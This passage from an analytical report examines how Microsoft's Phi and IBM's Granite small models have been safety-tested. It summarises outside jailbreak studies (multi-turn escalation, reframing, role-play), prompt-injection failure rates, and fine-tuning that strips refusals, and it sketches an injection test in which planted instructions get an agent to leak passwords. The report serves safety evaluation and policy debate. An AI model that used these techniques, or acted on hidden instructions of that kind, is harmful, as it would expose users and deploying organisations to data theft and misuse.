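Weakness is the only one of the three explanations that a capability test could check. Another Microsoft model suggests that weakness depends on more than size. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, released in July 2026, finds security faults in software. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) says that it builds on MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model. Free Press Journal describes the coding model as having five billion parameters, though that figure may count only active parameters. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber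 1 Flash Model Card* says that Microsoft restricts access to the cyber model because of the "dual-use nature" of its skills. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* says that the company's AI Red Team and an outside party both assessed the model.

Microsoft trained that model specifically for security work, so it isn't evidence that Phi or Granite has the same skills, though somebody could give them similar training.

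## What independent tests and the arguments say about the gap

Outsiders have tested several Phi models for harmful output but have published much less about Granite. Some of their results look far worse than the developers' own. None of these tests measures how much a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a network, so people arguing over whether IBM and Microsoft should run capability tests have to rely on indirect evidence.

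### Outside tests of Phi

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, grades chatbots with a safety benchmark called AILuminate. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, testers send a model single prompts in 12 hazard categories, and other models judge which responses break a written standard. The grade compares the model's violation rate with that of a reference, which combines two of the safest open-weight models under 15 billion parameters. "Good" means a violation rate between half and one and a half times the reference's, and "Very Good" means less than half.

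MLCommons graded Phi-3.5-MoE "Very Good", the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Phi-3.5-mini "Good", the same as GPT-4o. These grades support Microsoft's claim that its safety training works on simple requests. They don't cover longer conversations, in which Microsoft's testers got past Phi-3.5-MoE's safeguards with role-play. On its page of French results, where Phi-3.5-mini also earned "Good", MLCommons warns that the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a model's weaknesses but can't prove that it is safe.

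One of the 12 hazards is help with indiscriminate weapons, including chemical and biological ones. MLCommons grades each hazard separately, while IBM and Microsoft report no separate grade for weapons in their own documents. But a model can earn a good grade by refusing to share what it knows.

Phi-4 did much worse against attacks that lasted several turns than against single prompts. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then had another model attack it over several turns. A third model judged the responses. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

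| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |

Phi-4 tied for first place on single prompts and came fourth in conversations. Gradual escalation worked on it 49% of the time, and reframing a refused request worked 61%of the time.

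Microsoft reported a 7.3% defect rate for Phi-4 in its own jailbreak conversations. This is compatible with Cisco's higher figure, because Cisco used different attacks and a different judge, and counted a much wider range of failures, such as revealing hidden instructions. But Microsoft also described Phi-4's defences against multi-turn attacks as strong, without giving a success rate, and that is hard to reconcile with Cisco's finding that more than half of its multi-turn attacks succeeded.

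Phi-4's result isn't unusual for the industry. Cisco later tested 15 closed models, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that multi-turn attacks on them succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) concludes that single-prompt scores alone may be too weak a basis for safety decisions. Cisco has a commercial interest in alarming results. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge may have produced false positives, but the gap between 6% and 54% seems too large for those errors to explain.

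Promptfoo, another company with a security tool to promote, sent Phi-4-multimodal more than 1,600 prompts in 39 categories for its *Phi 4 Multimodal Instruct Security Report* (2025). The model passed an average of 65.7%. In the four categories closest to those Microsoft used (violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate), it failed about 22% of the time, compared with the 4% Microsoft reported. It also failed every jailbreak prompt in a set by Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker. Microsoft's claim in the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* that its models resist jailbreaks better than others of similar size could still be true if those other models would also have failed Promptfoo's tests.

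In Promptfoo's test, Phi-4-multimodal passed 80% of the prompts about weapons of mass destruction. Every pass rate in the report is consistent with 45 prompts per category, so the model probably passed 36 and failed 9. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 89%. The failures may not have been dangerous. A model can comply with a request but give advice that is wrong or already in textbooks, and it takes an expert to judge whether the advice is dangerous.

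### Outside tests of Granite

Granite is missing from both MLCommons lists and from Cisco's study of open models. MLCommons has drafted a jailbreak benchmark that covers open-weight models without naming them. None of this work can be used to check the AttaQ scores of 81 to 86 that IBM published for Granite 4.1.

IBM's best independent result is for Granite Guardian. Guardian 3.1 8B, Guardian 3.0 8B and Guardian 3.2 5B were the top three models on the GuardBench leaderboard, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. GuardBench includes French, German, Italian and Spanish as well as English, so the ranking is good evidence that those versions could recognise harmful text. All three are older than Guardian 4.1, and the ranking doesn't measure what a Granite language model writes when used without Guardian.

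### Safety training after further fine-tuning

The scores above describe models as the developers released them, but safety training seldom survives a deliberate attempt to remove it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that a small amount of further training removed most refusals from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. OpenAI easily did the same to gpt-oss, a much newer model.

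Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary data with no harmful content could also weaken refusals, though to a lesser extent. This finding probably matters more to IBM's customers. A bank that trains Granite on information about its mortgages might end up with a chatbot that is slightly easier to misuse. IBM's published scores would no longer apply to the bank's version, so the bank would have to repeat the safety tests.

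People outside IBM already retrain Granite and share the results. One example is armand0e's *Granite-4.2-30B-Fable-Distill*, a version of the 30B model trained on coding and tool-use examples from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It appears to be a good-faith attempt to make a better assistant, but retraining like this means that a Granite model in circulation can have different abilities from the one IBM tested.

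Neither company reports how well its safety training survives fine-tuning. IBM's card for the 30B model, reposted by bboyk in *granite-4.2-30b*, doesn't mention retraining in its section on limits. Microsoft released fine-tuning code with Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, but the safety section by Aneja and colleagues covers only the original model. Chang and colleagues credit Microsoft and three other developers with noting steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely, but don't describe Microsoft's steps. The tests in the safety section of the Phi-4 report all use prompts.

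### How far small models trail the frontier

A common reason for leaving out capability tests is that small models are well behind the best ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated from data up to August 2025 that the best models that can run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The table applies the same idea to Phi and Granite, using GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For each small model, it shows the latest record score in Epoch's data that the model had beaten by its release date. The Granite 4.1 score comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as reported in Design for Online's *Granite 4.1 30B*. The Granite 4.2 score is IBM's own, and IBM labels the test only "GPQA".

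| Small model | Released | Score | Earlier record beaten | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | April 2024 | 33.0% | GPT-4, June 2023 (31.0%) | 10 months |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 57.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (54.0%) | 6 months |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | April 2025 | 68.9% | o1-mini, September 2024 (62.0%) | 7 to 8 months |
| Granite 4.1 30B | April 2026 | 48.1% | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (47.0%) | 26 months |
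| Granite 4.2 30B | August 2026 | 66.4% | o1-mini, September 2024 (62.0%) | 23 months |

The Phi models fit Epoch's estimate, while Granite was about two years behind. The argument from weakness is therefore much stronger for Granite than for Phi.

Benchmarks like this probably make small models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. On LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, Phi-4 scored 1,258, below the 1,275 of a GPT-4 version that was 18 months older. *How far behind are open models* finds a similar pattern among open models in general, which trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

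The lag also protects people only for a while. If a closed model became able to help novices make a biological weapon, and models like Granite gained the same ability two years later, a developer that still assumed its small models were harmless would be wrong. Nobody knows whether small models catch up in weapons-related ability as fast as they do in exam scores, and testing them would help to find out.

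Granite's recent progress is another reason not to rely on old judgements. IBM built Granite 4.2 30B from the same base model as 4.1 30B, released four months earlier, but its science score was 18 points higher. Some of the gap may come from different test settings, but much of it probably comes from training the model to reason before it answers. If so, post-training alone raised the score a lot, and somebody else might improve a released model in the same way.

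### Marginal risk when stronger open models exist

Microsoft's case for releasing Phi-3 rested partly on marginal risk. Here is a rough version of the argument for small models in general, using invented numbers. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of making a working weapon with textbooks and web searches, 1.2% with a small model's help, and 2% with the strongest open model. The small model looks slightly dangerous compared with textbooks and web searches, but releasing it adds no risk if the attacker can already download the stronger model.

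Stronger open models are available. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open models have trailed closed models by about four months on its general capability index since January 2026.

The argument holds only if the attacker can use the stronger model, which usually needs far more expensive hardware. Attackers can rent that hardware, but some would rather not leave records with a cloud company. For an attacker limited to one computer, the relevant comparison is with other models that can run on it.

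On that comparison, Granite 4.2 still adds little, because an attacker who wanted a small model with a good knowledge of science already had better options. Epoch lists two open models of about the same size, EXAONE 4.0 32B and a version of Qwen3 30B, that scored 74% and 71% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. More than a year later, Granite 4.2 scored 66.4%.

It is harder to argue that Phi releases pose low marginal risk. When Phi-4 came out, its 57.5% was the highest GPQA Diamond score of any small model in Epoch's data, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus set a new record four months later. An attacker might still have had little use for either model because larger open models were available. But Microsoft needed evidence of low marginal risk more for these two models than for any other Phi model.

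A small model may also be mediocre overall but unusually good at one dangerous task, which a general index wouldn't reveal. If the stronger model's developer never tested it for weapons knowledge, the comparison is between two models whose weapons knowledge is unknown. Wallace and colleagues' warning about a series of small steps also applies, since every developer could justify its release by pointing to the model before it.

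### Cost and customers' priorities

Full capability testing is expensive, and IBM updates the Granite family often. Repeating all of OpenAI's gpt-oss testing for every Granite release would be hard to justify when better small models are already available.

Cost is a good reason for IBM and Microsoft not to copy OpenAI's testing in full, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing. Google's test of Gemma 3 shows that a developer can do something much cheaper. The two companies could ask a version of each new model that doesn't refuse a set of questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, and publish its score next to those of other open models. They would need worst-case fine-tuning only if the score came close to the highest of those. Microsoft's frontier framework already works in stages like this, and the company has contracts with outside experts in severe risks.

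Another defence is that customers mostly encounter ordinary harms, which is almost certainly true. A company using Phi is far more likely to have trouble with invented facts than with nerve agents, and Phi-4-multimodal passed only 44% of Promptfoo's tests on false information. IBM and Microsoft are right to spend most of their effort on such problems. But the victims of a weapon wouldn't mainly be their customers, so customers' priorities are a poor guide to how much testing the public needs.

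### Testing before and after release

A permanent release makes a mistake about a model's danger harder to correct, though it doesn't make the model itself more dangerous. A developer's capability test therefore isn't much use unless it comes before release.

Outsiders can check a developer's claims more easily when a model's weights are open. A biosecurity group could download Granite 4.2, remove its refusals and measure its biological knowledge without asking IBM. But Cisco and Promptfoo chose to test for jailbreaks and harmful text, which suits their products. Biological testing needs rarer skills, and few outside groups will want to use them on models that are probably weak.

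A reader can infer from Granite's general scores that it adds little risk, but can't check this directly because no one has published a result. A published score would also provide a baseline for later versions. If Granite 5 scored twice as high as 4.2 on questions about dangerous chemistry, IBM would know that it needed to re-examine its earlier assumption.

### Harmful actions as well as harmful text

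An agent can cause harm without writing anything offensive. It might delete the wrong files, send private data to a stranger or follow instructions on a web page to approve a payment.

IBM designed Granite 4.2 for this kind of work. According to the card that bboyk reposted, the training data included records of agents carrying out tasks, and the 30B model had a second round of fine-tuning with a larger share of these records. On its *Granite 4.2* page, IBM recommends the models for coding agents such as OpenHands, which can write code and run commands.

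Nine of the 20 benchmarks on the card test agents, and all nine measure success at legitimate tasks. The 30B model completed 29% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which involves working from a computer's command line. On τ³-bench, which tests agents in conversation with users, the 3B model's score is 45.78 on the card but 66.34 on an IBM web page. The card labels its figure an average, so the web page may report only part of the test.

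No benchmark on the card tests whether Granite refuses to carry out a harmful task or whether it ignores malicious instructions hidden in a document. Guardian checks tool calls for mistakes such as an invented account number, so a correctly written command to delete a customer database might pass.

Microsoft's position with Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B is similar. Aneja and colleagues trained it to find buttons, menus and text boxes on a screen, and it scored 88.2 on a test of this skill, ScreenSpot-v2, compared with 28.5 for Phi-4-multimodal. The model's two published defect rates come from content safety tests. When the model operates a computer, its output may be only a position on the screen, such as 0.62 across and 0.41 down. A judge looking for violence or hate would not flag those coordinates, even if they marked the button that transferred a customer's savings.

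The nearest outside evidence is Promptfoo's report on Phi-4-multimodal. The model passed 62% of Promptfoo's tests of whether it would exceed its authority and 31% of a set of prompt-injection tests, which use inputs meant to override a model's instructions. Microsoft didn't build that model mainly to operate computers, and Promptfoo doesn't describe connecting it to any, so these figures can't predict how often the 2026 model would take a harmful action.

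A proper test would put the agent in a simulated workplace. Testers could put fake passwords in one file, hide an instruction to email them to an outsider in another, and ask the agent to summarise both. They would count how often it sent the passwords. They could also ask it directly to break into a simulated server, then record whether it refused and, if not, how far it got. How far it got would also be some evidence of its cyber capability.

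The marginal-risk argument is much weaker for accidents and hijacked agents than for weapons, because it depends on an attacker being free to choose a better model. A company whose Granite agent leaks its passwords suffers the same loss whether or not a stronger open model was available.
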